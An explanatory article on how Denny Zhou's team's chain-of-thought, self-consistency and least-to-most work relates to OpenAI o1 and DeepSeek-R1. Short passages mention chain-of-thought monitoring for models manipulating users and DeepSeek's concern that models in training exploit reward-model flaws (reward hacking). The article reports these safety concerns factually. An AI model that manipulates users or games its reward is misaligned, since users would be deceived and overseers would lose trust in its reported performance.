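# Denny Zhou's influence on reasoning models, from OpenAI o1 to Gemini's thinking modes

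## What Zhou's team published before reasoning models

According to Google Research's profile *Denny Zhou*, Zhou founded and leads the reasoning team at Google Brain, which has since become part of Google DeepMind. Zhou also co-founded the Conference on Language Modeling and chaired its 2024 meeting. From 2022 on, the team published a series of methods for improving language models' answers by having the models write down intermediate steps first.

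A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and produces text by picking one token after another. A model trained only on this prediction task is a base model. Developers usually train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model to imitate given solutions, often written by people. In reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning, the model makes its own attempts, a verifier scores them, for example by comparing them with the known answer, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI o1, DeepSeek-R1 and the thinking modes of Google's Gemini, are language models that developers trained, usually by RL fine-tuning, to write out a long series of steps before answering. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, so any influence has to start with the team's work from before that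 date.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

Zhou gave the fullest account of this work in a guest lecture on 29 April 2025 for the Stanford seminar CS25: Transformers United. In the slides, *LLM Reasoning*, Zhou (2025) defined reasoning narrowly, as the intermediate tokens between a question and its answer. The running example is the toy task of joining the last letters of the words in "artificial intelligence". A model could output "le" immediately, but one that reasons first writes that "artificial" ends in "l" and "intelligence" ends in "e", then joins the letters to make "le". These written steps are called a chain of thought.

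Zhou invented the task when setting up the team. In the lecture *Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhou recalled that the first version asked for first letters and the models handled it well, presumably because the web is full of initials. When Zhou switched to last letters, every model failed. Because Zhou picked the task for being one that models could not do, it clearly shows that written steps can help, but it is a poor guide to how much they help in general.

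Chain-of-thought prompting changes the prompt, the text that a user gives the model, but not the model itself. An ordinary few-shot prompt puts a few solved examples before the new question. In an earlier deck also titled *LLM Reasoning*, Zhou (2024) gave a model two such examples, "Elon Musk" with the answer "nk" and "Bill Gates" with "ls", but the model failed when asked about "Barack Obama". When the examples also explained how to take the last letter of each word and join them, the model wrote out the same steps for the new name and arrived at "ka". A single example with the steps included was enough.

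Wei, Wang and colleagues tested chain-of-thought prompting on five families of models in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). For arithmetic, they wrote eight word problems with worked solutions and placed them before each test question. The examples in the comparison prompt gave only the answers. The models always chose the most probable next token (greedy decoding). The hardest arithmetic benchmark was GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps each.

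| Model | GSM8K, answers only (%) | GSM8K, with worked steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM 62B | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM 540B | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 175B | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| LaMDA 137B | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| Codex | 19.7 | 63.1 |

The number after each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the adjustable values in the network. Small models got slightly worse. They wrote fluent steps that made no sense and led to wrong answers. Wei and colleagues put the threshold for a benefit at roughly 100 billion parameters, although in their own results PaLM 62B's score had already tripled. The gain also depended on the problem. On one-step arithmetic, PaLM 540B scored 94.1% with or without the steps.

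The team tested whether the steps helped only by giving the model more computation, since every extra token is another pass through the network. They prompted LaMDA 137B to write a row of dots before its answer, as many as there were characters in the equation it needed. It scored 6.4% on GSM8K, about the same as with no steps. It scored 6.1% when the explanation came after the answer and 5.4% when it wrote only an equation. At least for this model on this benchmark, the benefit came from writing steps in words before the answer. The team left open whether a network that does this is "actually 'reasoning'".

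### Earlier work on intermediate steps

The underlying idea was by then five years old. In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017), Ling, Yogatama and colleagues collected about 100,000 algebra problems with written explanations and trained a model from scratch to produce an explanation and then choose an answer. Their abstract describes deriving the answer "through a series of small steps". Zhou later put that phrase on a slide as the key idea and credited it to them. In the Stanford lecture he called the paper ground-breaking and urged the audience to read it.

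GSM8K came from OpenAI. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had people write 8,500 problems with solutions in ordinary language, and fine-tuned GPT-3 models on them. A 6-billion-parameter model scored 5.2% when fine-tuned to give the answer directly and 20.6% when it wrote the solution first. They noted this effect only in passing, but the Google team would make it the subject of its work. They also trained a second model as a verifier, to estimate whether a solution was correct. At test time the first model wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one that the verifier ranked highest. The best such system reached 55%, the record that PaLM 540B narrowly beat with eight examples in a prompt. PaLM had three times as many parameters, so prompting alone does not account for that result.

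The closest earlier work was the scratchpad paper, *Show Your Work* (2021), in which Nye, Andreassen and colleagues trained models to write out intermediate results when adding long numbers or tracing the execution of a program. They reported that the benefit appeared even with a few examples in the prompt. Given this precedent, the chain-of-thought paper's contribution looks narrower than its reputation, though still substantial. Wei and colleagues wrote the steps in everyday language, applied one method to arithmetic, common sense and symbol puzzles without any training, and measured how the effect grew with model size. Maarten Bosma co-wrote both papers, and Wei and colleagues thanked four other scratchpad authors for discussions.

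A few months after the chain-of-thought paper, Kojima, Gu and colleagues, mostly at the University of Tokyo, removed the examples as well. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), they appended "Let's think step by step" to each question, which raised a GPT-3 model's accuracy on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%. Shixiang Shane Gu worked at Google Brain, but Zhou was not an author. Zhou at first took the paper for a joke. Zhou then tried the prompt on PaLM and was shocked that it worked there too, knowing how Google had built the model and that nobody had prepared it for such a prompt. Zhou said the paper had greatly inspired later research by Zhou's team.

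Zhou wrote on the slides that the sentence "performs much worse than few-shot" prompting. With eight worked examples, the same GPT-3 model scored 48.7% on GSM8K, eight points higher than with the sentence. The larger lesson was that the model could already write useful steps. In 2024, Zhou and Xuezhi Wang took this further by drawing out such steps with no special prompt.

### Self-consistency

Chain-of-thought prompting leaves a mismatch between what the model's decoding looks for and what the user wants. Write $q$ for the question, $r$ for a reasoning path (one particular chain of thought) and $a$ for the final answer. Greedy decoding goes after the single most probable text, path and answer together:

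$$\arg\max_{r,\,a} P(r, a \mid q)$$

It can miss even that, because a probable first token may lead only to improbable continuations. The user does not care about the path, and wants the most probable answer:

$$\arg\max_{a} P(a \mid q), \qquad P(a \mid q) = \sum_{r} P(r, a \mid q)$$

The sum runs over every path that ends in $a$, which statisticians call marginalising over $r$. The two maxima can fall on different answers, as they do in a variation on a problem that Zhou likes to use. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day; she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, which earns her $18. Suppose that the model's most likely solution, with probability 0.30, contains a mistake and ends in $26. Three other solutions, with probabilities 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, reach $18 by different routes, and the last 0.10 is spread over other answers. The most likely solution is wrong, but the probability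 of $18 is 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.60, twice that of $26.

There are far too many paths to add up, but sampling can estimate the total. If the model writes many solutions, choosing each token at random according to its probability, each path appears roughly in proportion to its probability. The share of samples ending in $a$, whatever their paths, is therefore an estimate of $P(a \mid q)$. In the example, 40 samples would contain about 24 votes for $18 and 12 for $26, and the wrong answer would win only about one time in fifty.

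Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced this method, called self-consistency, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, two months after chain-of-thought prompting. With 40 samples per question, PaLM 540B rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a gain of 17.9 points, with no training and no verifier. The strongest GPT-3 model in the test gained the same amount, from 60.1% to 78.0%. UL2, a weak model with 20 billion parameters, rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%. In practice, the team sampled with settings that favour probable tokens, so the vote estimates a somewhat sharpened version of the model's distribution.

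Wang and colleagues also checked whether the votes should count equally. Weighting each solution by its probability, adjusted for length, gave 74.1%, no improvement on a plain count. They explained this by saying that the model assigned its solutions similar probabilities. The derivation suggests a simpler reason. Random sampling already favours probable solutions, so weighting the votes would count that probability twice.

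Cobbe and colleagues had already taken a majority vote among the solutions their verifier ranked highest. Self-consistency dropped the verifier, which made it easy to adopt. Drawing more samples gives a better estimate of the model's most probable answer, but when that answer is wrong, more samples make the vote more likely to return it. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Still, the size of the majority helps indicate how reliable an answer is. Zhou reported that accuracy on GSM8K was close to 100% when more than 80% of the samples agreed.

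Later reports on models list the same procedure as majority vote, consensus or cons@k, where k is the number of samples. They compare it with pass@1, the average accuracy when the model gives one sampled answer per question. Forty samples take about forty times as much computation as one. Developers now use the term "inference-time compute" for computation done while answering, whether it goes into more samples or longer chains of thought. Zhou complained in the lecture that the term means little unless someone specifies which of these is increasing.

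### Least-to-most prompting

Worked examples carry over badly to problems longer than the examples. With two-word names in the prompt, PaLM 540B solved nearly all two-word cases of the last-letter task but only 63% of those with four words. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) addressed this by splitting the work into two stages. A first prompt shows the model how to break a problem into easier ones. A second has the model solve those in order, with each earlier question and answer added to the prompt for the next. For a list of three words, the model joins the last letters of the first two, then adds the last letter of the third. On lists of 12 words, a GPT-3 model scored 74.0% this way, against 31.8% with chain-of-thought prompting and zero when the examples gave only answers.

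Least-to-most prompting had a striking result on SCAN, a benchmark for translating commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions. In its hardest version, the test commands need longer sequences than any in the training data. Least-to-most prompting solved 99.7% of them, compared with 16.2% for chain-of-thought prompting and 16.7% for a prompt with no intermediate steps. Specialised systems for SCAN had trained on more than 15,000 examples, whereas the least-to-most prompts contained 8 examples of splitting commands and 14 of translating them.

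That result depends heavily on the prompt. Zhou and colleagues chose the 14 translations to cover the whole meaning of SCAN's small vocabulary, and they worked out by hand how to break its commands into parts. The experiment shows that a model can apply a good decomposition to commands far longer than those in its examples. It doesn't test whether the model could find a decomposition itself in a field where nobody has written one down.

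### What intermediate tokens add in theory

In February 2024, Zhou and three co-authors from Stanford and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago gave a mathematical account of why writing out intermediate steps helps language models. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all positions in the text in parallel. The number of layers, called the depth, therefore limits how many operations the model can perform in sequence before it produces the next token, however long the question is.

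Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, measured problems by the Boolean circuits that solve them, where a circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates and its size is the number of gates. Their main theorem, for any polynomial $T$, reads:

$$\mathsf{SIZE}[T(n)] \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}[T(n), \log n, 1]$$

The left side is the set of problems that circuits with on the order of $T(n)$ gates can solve for inputs of length $n$. The right side is the set that a transformer of fixed depth can solve after writing on the order of $T(n)$ intermediate tokens, using numbers of constant precision and embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the network) whose size grows as $\log n$.

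The proof constructs the transformer, assigning one token to each gate. The encoding of each position stores which gate comes next, its type, and where its two inputs are. At each step, the attention mechanism, which retrieves information from earlier tokens, fetches the two input values. The next part of the layer computes the gate, and the model writes the result as a new token. Later steps can read that token as if it were part of the question, so each step has the transformer's full depth available again.

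Without such tokens, the same kind of transformer cannot tell whether a long enough string of bits holds an even or odd number of ones, a task that becomes trivial if it can write a running tally. LaMDA's failure to benefit from a row of dots is consistent with this, since dots carry no intermediate result forward. A chain whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input length also adds nothing in this setting. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), an earlier analysis by others, had similarly found that a logarithmic chain adds little and a linear one considerably more.

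In the Stanford lecture, Zhou used the theorem to argue for training models to write longer outputs, and described it as a result about "constant-size transformers". That description is a little loose, because the embeddings grow with the input and the definition allows different weights for each input length. A more serious gap in the argument is that the theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist but gives no reason to think training will find them.

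Li and colleagues did train small transformers on problems of this type. When the task was to compose long series of permutations of five objects, models that wrote no intermediate steps mostly stayed near 20% accuracy, the rate of blind guessing, while models that wrote steps learned the task well. But the researchers had designed the steps themselves and trained the models to reproduce them. They did not test whether a model rewarded only for right answers would discover useful steps, which RL fine-tuning depends on.

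### Who wrote the papers

Jason Wei, who later joined OpenAI and worked on o1, is first author on the chain-of-thought paper, and Xuezhi Wang is first author on the self-consistency paper. Zhou is listed last on both, the position machine-learning papers usually give the senior researcher, and is a corresponding author along with the first author. Zhou is first author on the third prompting paper, which covers least-to-most prompting, and third of four authors on the theorem paper.

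Zhou, Wei, Wang, Dale Schuurmans, Quoc Le and Ed Chi are the six people credited on all three prompting papers. The author lists don't show who first had which idea, and "Zhou's influence" partly means the influence of this group. The last-letter task is the only part of the work that Zhou has publicly claimed sole credit for, which he did in the Stanford lecture.

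## OpenAI o1 and the former Google researchers behind it

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and released an early version, o1-preview, the same day. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), describes a language model that learned, through large-scale reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Jason Wei, the first author of the chain-of-thought paper, was one of o1's main contributors. If Zhou's team directly influenced a reasoning model, o1 is a likely example. But OpenAI revealed little about the method, and the researchers who have spoken about its origins mostly describe work inside the company.

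### What OpenAI disclosed

The announcement contains two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students. Accuracy rises in one as OpenAI uses more computation for reinforcement learning, and in the other as the model uses more computation on each question. The computation scales are logarithmic, so each further gain requires multiplying the computation. Both charts plot pass@1, so the extra computation in the second seems to go into longer chains of thought rather than voting among many samples.

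The second chart fits Li and colleagues' theorem about longer chains of thought, but OpenAI did not mention the theorem. The theorem also does not predict how accurate a trained model will be.

On the 2024 AIME exams, o1 scored 74.4% with one sample per question, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous flagship. In simulated programming contests, o1 reached the 89th percentile of human competitors and GPT-4o the 11th. OpenAI also wrote that recent models did so well on GSM8K, the benchmark through which chain-of-thought prompting became well known, that it was no longer useful for distinguishing between them.

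The post leaves out the reinforcement learning algorithm, the training problems, the model's size and how attempts were judged. OpenAI also hid the chains of thought, citing competitive advantage as one reason, and showed users a summary written by the model. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Brown, who worked on o1, compared the decision to keeping a model's weights private.

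Another reason for hiding the text was safety. OpenAI wanted to be able to check it for signs that a model was manipulating its user, a practice now known as chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI argued that this would work only if the model could express its thoughts freely. The company therefore could not train the model to make its hidden text comply with company policies, and it did not want to show users text produced without that training.

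The meaning of "chain of thought" had changed by the time of o1. Wei and Zhou used it in 2022 for steps that a few examples in a prompt could draw out of an ordinary model. OpenAI uses it for something the model practises, writing that o1 "learns to hone its chain of thought". At an online event in October 2024, three of o1's developers said that prompt writers have no real control over how the model thinks, and that prompting produces shorter and worse steps than reinforcement learning does (El-Kishky, Ren and Parascandolo, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, 2024). Hongyu Ren advised against telling o1 to think step by step, since it already does.

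The old phrase "Think step by step" still appears in OpenAI's announcement, in one of the sample problems, which uses a cipher. Each pair of letters stands for the letter halfway between them in the alphabet, so "oy" (the 15th and 25th letters) stands for "t" (the 20th). The phrase is the solution to the solved example in the prompt. This looks like a reference to prompting research, though the wording is closest to the sentence that Kojima and colleagues made famous, in a paper that Zhou did not write.

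OpenAI's o1 announcement mentions no paper by Zhou's team. Its footnotes accompany remarks on rival models, a mathematics benchmark and a rating system, not the description of the method, and the only papers it cites by author are the sources of safety tests. But it is a product announcement rather than a research paper, and it doesn't credit OpenAI's own earlier work either, so the missing citations are weak evidence about where the ideas came from.

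### Voting and learned scoring

Self-consistency is the easiest of the team's methods to recognise in the announcement. OpenAI reported scores for single answers and for a "majority vote (consensus)" among 64 samples. GPQA Diamond, the other test in the table, consists of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

| Model | AIME, one sample (%) | AIME, vote of 64 (%) | GPQA Diamond, one sample (%) | GPQA Diamond, vote of 64 (%) |
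|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 13.4 | 50.6 | 56.1 |
| o1-preview | 44.6 | 56.7 | 73.3 | 78.3 |
| o1 | 74.4 | 83.3 | 77.3 | 78.0 |

The 78.3% for o1-preview is probably a mistake. OpenAI also published scores by subject, and voting raised o1-preview's scores by only 0.1 points in physics and 0.3 in chemistry. Its biology score rose by 7.8 points, but biology makes up too little of the test to raise the total by five points. The subject scores imply a total of about 74%.

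In the Stanford lecture, Zhou pointed to the consensus results as a great improvement from self-consistency. That is fair for AIME, where voting raised o1's score by nearly nine points. On GPQA Diamond it added less than one point, and o1's score on the biology questions fell slightly, from 69.2% to 68.4%. The format may partly explain the difference. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so wrong answers scatter and the correct one can win with a modest share of the votes. GPQA questions have only four options, so wrong answers coincide more often. But GPT-4o gained 5.5 points from voting on the same questions, so the format cannot fully explain o1's small gain. Perhaps o1 tends to repeat the same wrong answer when it misses a science question. OpenAI did not publish the individual answers that would settle this.

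Zhou would also have objected to the label. Slides on his website for a 2023 conference talk, *Teach LLMs to Reason*, describe self-consistency as marginalisation over reasoning paths, followed by "Don't be superficial to interpret it as majority voting!" The procedure is the same under either description. Voting is an old idea, though, and Cobbe and colleagues had already used it at OpenAI. The consensus scores show that self-consistency had become a standard way to report results by 2024, but not that it played any part in training o1.

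For OpenAI's best AIME result, the model wrote 1,000 solutions to each question and a learned scoring function, a model trained to rate answers, chose the best one. This brought the average to 93%, or 13.9 questions out of 15, compared with 12.5 for the vote. The comparison is uneven because the scorer had almost sixteen times as many solutions to choose from. This is recognisably the verifier method of Cobbe and colleagues, which self-consistency had seemed to make unnecessary.

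Programming contests show why OpenAI kept the older approach. Two correct programs rarely match line for line, so OpenAI could not simply count matching answers. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and had it write many candidate programs for each of six problems. The rules allowed 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI chose which programs to submit using the contest's public tests, further tests that the model wrote, and a learned scoring function. The system earned 213 points, against an average of 156 for submissions picked at random. With 10,000 submissions allowed per problem, it scored 362 points, enough for a gold medal, without any selection.

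### Learning to correct mistakes

OpenAI wrote that o1 learns to break difficult steps into simpler ones, to try another approach when one fails, and to "recognize and correct its mistakes". Breaking steps down resembles least-to-most prompting, but people have always solved problems this way, and o1 had no prompt showing it how to divide a problem. The claim about correcting mistakes is more interesting, because Zhou's team had published evidence that language models could not do this.

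In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues, with Zhou as last author, asked a model a question, told it to review its answer for problems, and then asked it to answer again using the review. GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 75.9% to 75.1% after one round and 74.7% after two. GPT-4's accuracy on 200 of the questions fell from 95.5% to 91.5% and then 89.0%. GPT-3.5 usually kept its first answer, but when it changed its answer, it was more likely to replace a correct one with a wrong one than to correct a mistake.

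Other researchers had reported that self-correction worked. Huang and colleagues traced the difference to the rule those researchers used for when to stop, which was to compare each answer with the known solution and ask for a revision only if the answer was wrong. Under that rule GPT-3.5 rose to 84.3%, since it was never asked to revise a correct answer. But the rule requires already knowing the solution, in which case a user doesn't need the model.

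The team also tested a method in which several copies of a model debate their answers. Three copies debating for two rounds produced six answers and reached 83.2%, while a simple vote among six independent answers reached 85.3%. In this test, having the copies criticize each other's answers gave no benefit beyond that of sampling several answers.

Researchers at OpenAI had similar doubts. Hunter Lightman told Sequoia Capital that he had waited a long time to see a language model backtrack and had come to think he never would, because such models only predict one token after another. Then his group trained a model with the method that led to o1. It scored higher on mathematics than any system they had built, and when it got stuck it wrote things like "Wait, this is wrong. Let me take a step back". Brown said the researchers had long discussed how to produce this behaviour, and that it appeared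 almost by itself once they let the model think for longer.

The two findings are compatible. Huang and colleagues studied models that nobody had trained to revise their work, and they asked for revisions after the model had given an answer. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever habits lead to correct answers, including rechecking a doubtful step in the middle of a solution. The earlier experiments made self-correction look better than it was by relying on known solutions, but these are legitimate in training, which can use them to teach a model which of its corrections to trust. The "yet" in the paper's title now looks justified. Nothing suggests, however, that the paper guided OpenAI, and the announcement includes examples of o1 correcting itself but no count of how often its corrections helped.

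### Wei and Chung's route from Google

The clearest connection between Zhou's team and o1 is the researchers who moved from Google to OpenAI. According to a speaker biography from the AI Accelerator Institute, Jason Wei worked at Google Brain from 2020 to 2023 and on o1 at OpenAI in 2024. At Google, Wei co-wrote all three of the prompting papers with Zhou. *Language Models Perform Reasoning via Chain of Thought* (Wei and Zhou, 2022), the Google blog post that announced the first paper, carries only their two names.

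Hyung Won Chung also moved from Google to OpenAI. While at Google, he was first author of *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (2022), with Wei and Zhou among the many co-authors. The paper is a step between prompting and o1. Chung and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM on about 1,800 tasks phrased as instructions, including nine datasets with written chains of thought. Fine-tuning without those nine datasets damaged the model's ability to reason in steps, while including them improved it. So by late 2022, members and close collaborators of Zhou's team were already training models to produce chains of thought, though by imitating written solutions rather than by reinforcement learning.

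OpenAI lists Wei and Chung among 21 "foundational contributors" to o1's reasoning research. The list is alphabetical and does not describe what anyone did. David Dohan, a co-author of Google's scratchpad paper, is listed one tier down. Google's influence on o1 therefore extended beyond Zhou's team.

Wei has explained how one line of work led to the other in the lecture slides *Scaling paradigms for large language models*. Wei starts with a weakness of next-word prediction, which is that a model spends the same computation on every token, however hard it is to predict. One slide asks the audience to pretend to be ChatGPT and immediately pick the square of ((8−2)×3+4)³/8 from a list. The bracket comes to 22, its cube divided by 8 is 1,331, and the square of that is 1,771,561. Almost everyone would need paper and a few minutes to work this out. Wei presents chain-of-thought prompting as a way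 to let the model spend more computation on hard problems like this.

The next slide is titled "The limitation with CoT prompting". A prompted model imitates the reasoning in its training data, and most reasoning on the internet is a tidy solution written up after the answer was found. Wei wants the "inner 'stream of thought'" instead, with its false starts and changes of plan. People seldom publish that, so a model would not learn it from more imitation. Wei proposes applying reinforcement learning to the chain of thought, which works best on problems whose solutions are easier to check than to find, such as a sudoku. The slides then introduce o1.

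Wei's talk is the best documentary evidence that the 2022 work led to o1, because he worked on both. But he gave it after o1's release, had good reason to see the two projects as a single line of work, and was explaining the ideas rather than recounting how OpenAI arrived at them. His slides also credit o1 to "most of the company".

In July 2025 Wei and Chung left OpenAI for Meta's new superintelligence group, according to The Decoder's *Meta hires two more leading OpenAI researchers for its superalignment team* (2025), which relied on a report in *Wired*. That week Wei wrote a post comparing life to reinforcement learning, in which he said that imitation is necessary at first, but "beating the teacher requires walking your own path" (VCPost, 2025). Zhou had made a similar point about training data to the Stanford audience three months before, saying that a model can learn more from solutions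 it generates itself than from solutions written by people.

Zhou also said in the lecture that a leader of OpenAI's deep research project was a former intern of his, who joined the company after a PhD and "invented" the product. He did not name the person. OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that searches the web at length and writes a report, in February 2025 with the post *Introducing deep research*. Zhou described it as the same idea as two of his team's prompting methods, in which a model recalls a related problem or a general principle before tackling the question. The resemblance is loose, because those methods draw on what the model already knows, whereas deep research reads sources on the web. The internship alone does not show that the product came from the work the two did together.

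### OpenAI's own research

OpenAI had been working on the same problem since before the chain-of-thought paper. Giambattista Parascandolo joined the company in 2021 to study reasoning, and at the October 2024 event he showed slides from one of his first research meetings there. He had asked GPT-3 how many kilograms of potatoes a shop sold if it sold 29 7-kilogram bags in the morning and 17 in the afternoon. GPT-3 answered 46, the number of bags. When Parascandolo told it to think about the problem first, it calculated 203 kilograms for the morning and 119 for the afternoon and added them to get 322.

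In another test he gave GPT-3 a list of objects to count. It answered 20 and gave the correct answer, which he recalled as 14, a probability of only 2%. When he told it to break the task down step by step, it went through the list and counted 14. His charts showed the same improvement across a set of mathematics problems.

Wei and colleagues published their paper in January 2022, and Kojima and colleagues published theirs that May. If Parascandolo's dates are right, someone at OpenAI had independently found the effect, and even a version of the famous sentence. The evidence is a recollection supported by old slides, not a publication, but it is specific, and anyone with access to GPT-3 could easily have stumbled on the effect. El-Kishky and colleagues described the next obstacle as the one Wei identified, that the thought process is hard to find in training data because "people don't really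 write down their inner monologue anywhere". OpenAI got around this with reinforcement learning.

A second strand came from OpenAI's work on verifiers. Karl Cobbe and Vineet Kosaraju, who co-wrote the 2021 GSM8K paper, are foundational contributors to o1. So are Lightman and Ilya Sutskever, who wrote *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) with them. For that paper, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected about 800,000 human judgements of single steps in mathematical solutions and trained a model to predict them. When the model chose among 1,860 solutions to each problem from MATH, a benchmark of competition questions, it picked a correct one 78.2% of the time. The figure was 72.4% for a scorer trained only on whether final answers were right, and 69.6% for majority voting, the self-consistency method developed by Zhou's team.

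Lightman told Sequoia Capital that his group had built "various different bespoke systems" for mathematics, and that the method behind o1 outperformed all of them. This suggests that o1 was not a product of step-by-step supervision, though OpenAI has not said whether judgements of single steps played any role in its training.

Brown built poker-playing programs before he joined OpenAI, and that work convinced him that such systems gain a lot from time to think. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, took about 30 seconds over a move, and Brown noted that it was worse than top humans when it had to move instantly. It used the time to search through possible continuations, a technique that suits Go but not poker. Brown wanted a way of thinking longer that would work for anything, and chains of thought provided one because a model can write about any subject. Lightman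 remembered him repeatedly asking, "Why don't we let the model think for longer?"

Brown's argument explains why OpenAI wanted its models to use more computation on an answer, and it does not draw on Zhou's work. The models use that computation to write out steps in ordinary language, a method Zhou's team had studied more thoroughly than anyone else, and two researchers who had published with the team helped build it at OpenAI. Zhou has not claimed more influence than this. He said in the lecture that he believed "multiple institutions independently discovered this idea", referring to the decision to train chains of thought with reinforcement learning.

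## DeepSeek-R1 and where its training method came from

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released R1 in January 2025, four months after o1, and published the model's weights and a paper on its training, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Readers can therefore compare R1's training method step by step with the work of Zhou's team, which they can't do for o1 because OpenAI has kept its method secret. The paper has two versions, the original and a much longer revision, which differ in some of the scores they report and in the earlier research they cite.

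### R1-Zero

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, without any supervised fine-tuning. Each training step starts with questions that have known answers or, for programming, a set of tests. A fixed template contains instructions to think first and then answer, with tags around each part, but no advice on how to think. The model writes several answers to each question, and simple rules score each one, with separate rewards for being correct and for putting the thinking inside its tags.

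The template serves much the same purpose as Kojima and colleagues' prompt "Let's think step by step". So a prompt produced R1-Zero's first chains of thought, and reinforcement learning then developed them.

An algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) turns the scores into a change to the model. For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, it gives answer $i$ the advantage

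$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the model writes four answers, all in the right format, and only the first is correct. The format reward is the same for all four and cancels out, leaving rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. If three of the four were correct, each correct answer would get only about 0.58, so a rare success counts for more than a routine one. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the model learns only from questions it gets right some of the time.

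GRPO then adjusts the model's parameters to increase the group's average value of

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{KL}$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the adjusted model, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. Clipping removes any benefit from moving a probability more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ in the favoured direction, and the last term penalises differences from a reference copy of the model.

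Other algorithms usually train a second network, about as large as the model, to estimate how well the model should do on each question. GRPO instead uses the average score of a group of sampled answers, which takes less computation. DeepSeek introduced it in a 2024 paper on mathematics. Unlike self-consistency, which takes a vote among the samples, GRPO compares each one with a known answer.

DeepSeek avoided learned scoring models for R1-Zero because a model in training tends to exploit their flaws, a problem known as reward hacking. It tried scoring individual reasoning steps, as Lightman and colleagues had done at OpenAI, and a tree search inspired by AlphaGo, but neither worked well enough to keep.

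In the January 2025 version of the paper, R1-Zero's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME exams rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, and a majority vote among 64 samples reached 86.7%. The revised version reports an average of 77.9% and the same voted score. That score beat o1's 83.3% by only one question, since the two exams have 30 questions in total.

The chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, although DeepSeek did not reward length. DeepSeek counted words that suggest second thoughts, such as "mistake", "verify" and "wrong", and found that they became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" hardly appeared early on and became common only after about 8,000 training steps. With these counts, DeepSeek measured a habit that OpenAI's researchers had described emerging in their own model.

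### R1's added stages

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and often mixed languages. To make a more usable model, DeepSeek returned to the base model and trained it in four stages.

1. **Cold start.** DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand long chains of thought. It obtained such examples by prompting models, sometimes with a worked solution in the prompt, and by cleaning up R1-Zero's output. Human annotators refined the results.
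2. **Reinforcement learning on reasoning.** This repeated R1-Zero's training, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. That reward slightly lowered accuracy, but DeepSeek kept it for readability.
3. **Fine-tuning on selected output.** The model from the second stage wrote several solutions per question, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and fine-tuned the original base model on the whole set.
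4. **A second round of reinforcement learning.** Rule-based rewards still covered mathematics, code and logic, while learned reward models scored helpfulness and harmlessness.

R1 scored 79.8% on AIME with one sample per question, against 79.2% for the December 2024 version of o1. The worked solutions in the first stage's prompts are the training method's most direct use of the Google team's work. However, worked examples in the prompt consistently lowered the finished model's performance, and DeepSeek advises users to state the problem without any.

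### What DeepSeek cites

The January edition refers to chains of thought throughout but does not cite the 2022 paper on chain-of-thought prompting. It cites two works that Zhou co-wrote: the self-consistency paper, as the source of the majority vote on AIME, and an instruction-following benchmark on which DeepSeek tested R1.

The revision gives more credit to earlier work. In a new section on related work, DeepSeek writes that chain-of-thought prompting "revolutionized how LLMs approach complex reasoning tasks". It cites self-consistency for combining several reasoning paths and least-to-most prompting for splitting a problem into smaller questions. It also cites a later paper on hard benchmark tasks, co-authored by Zhou and Wei, as evidence that the benefit of written steps grows with model size.

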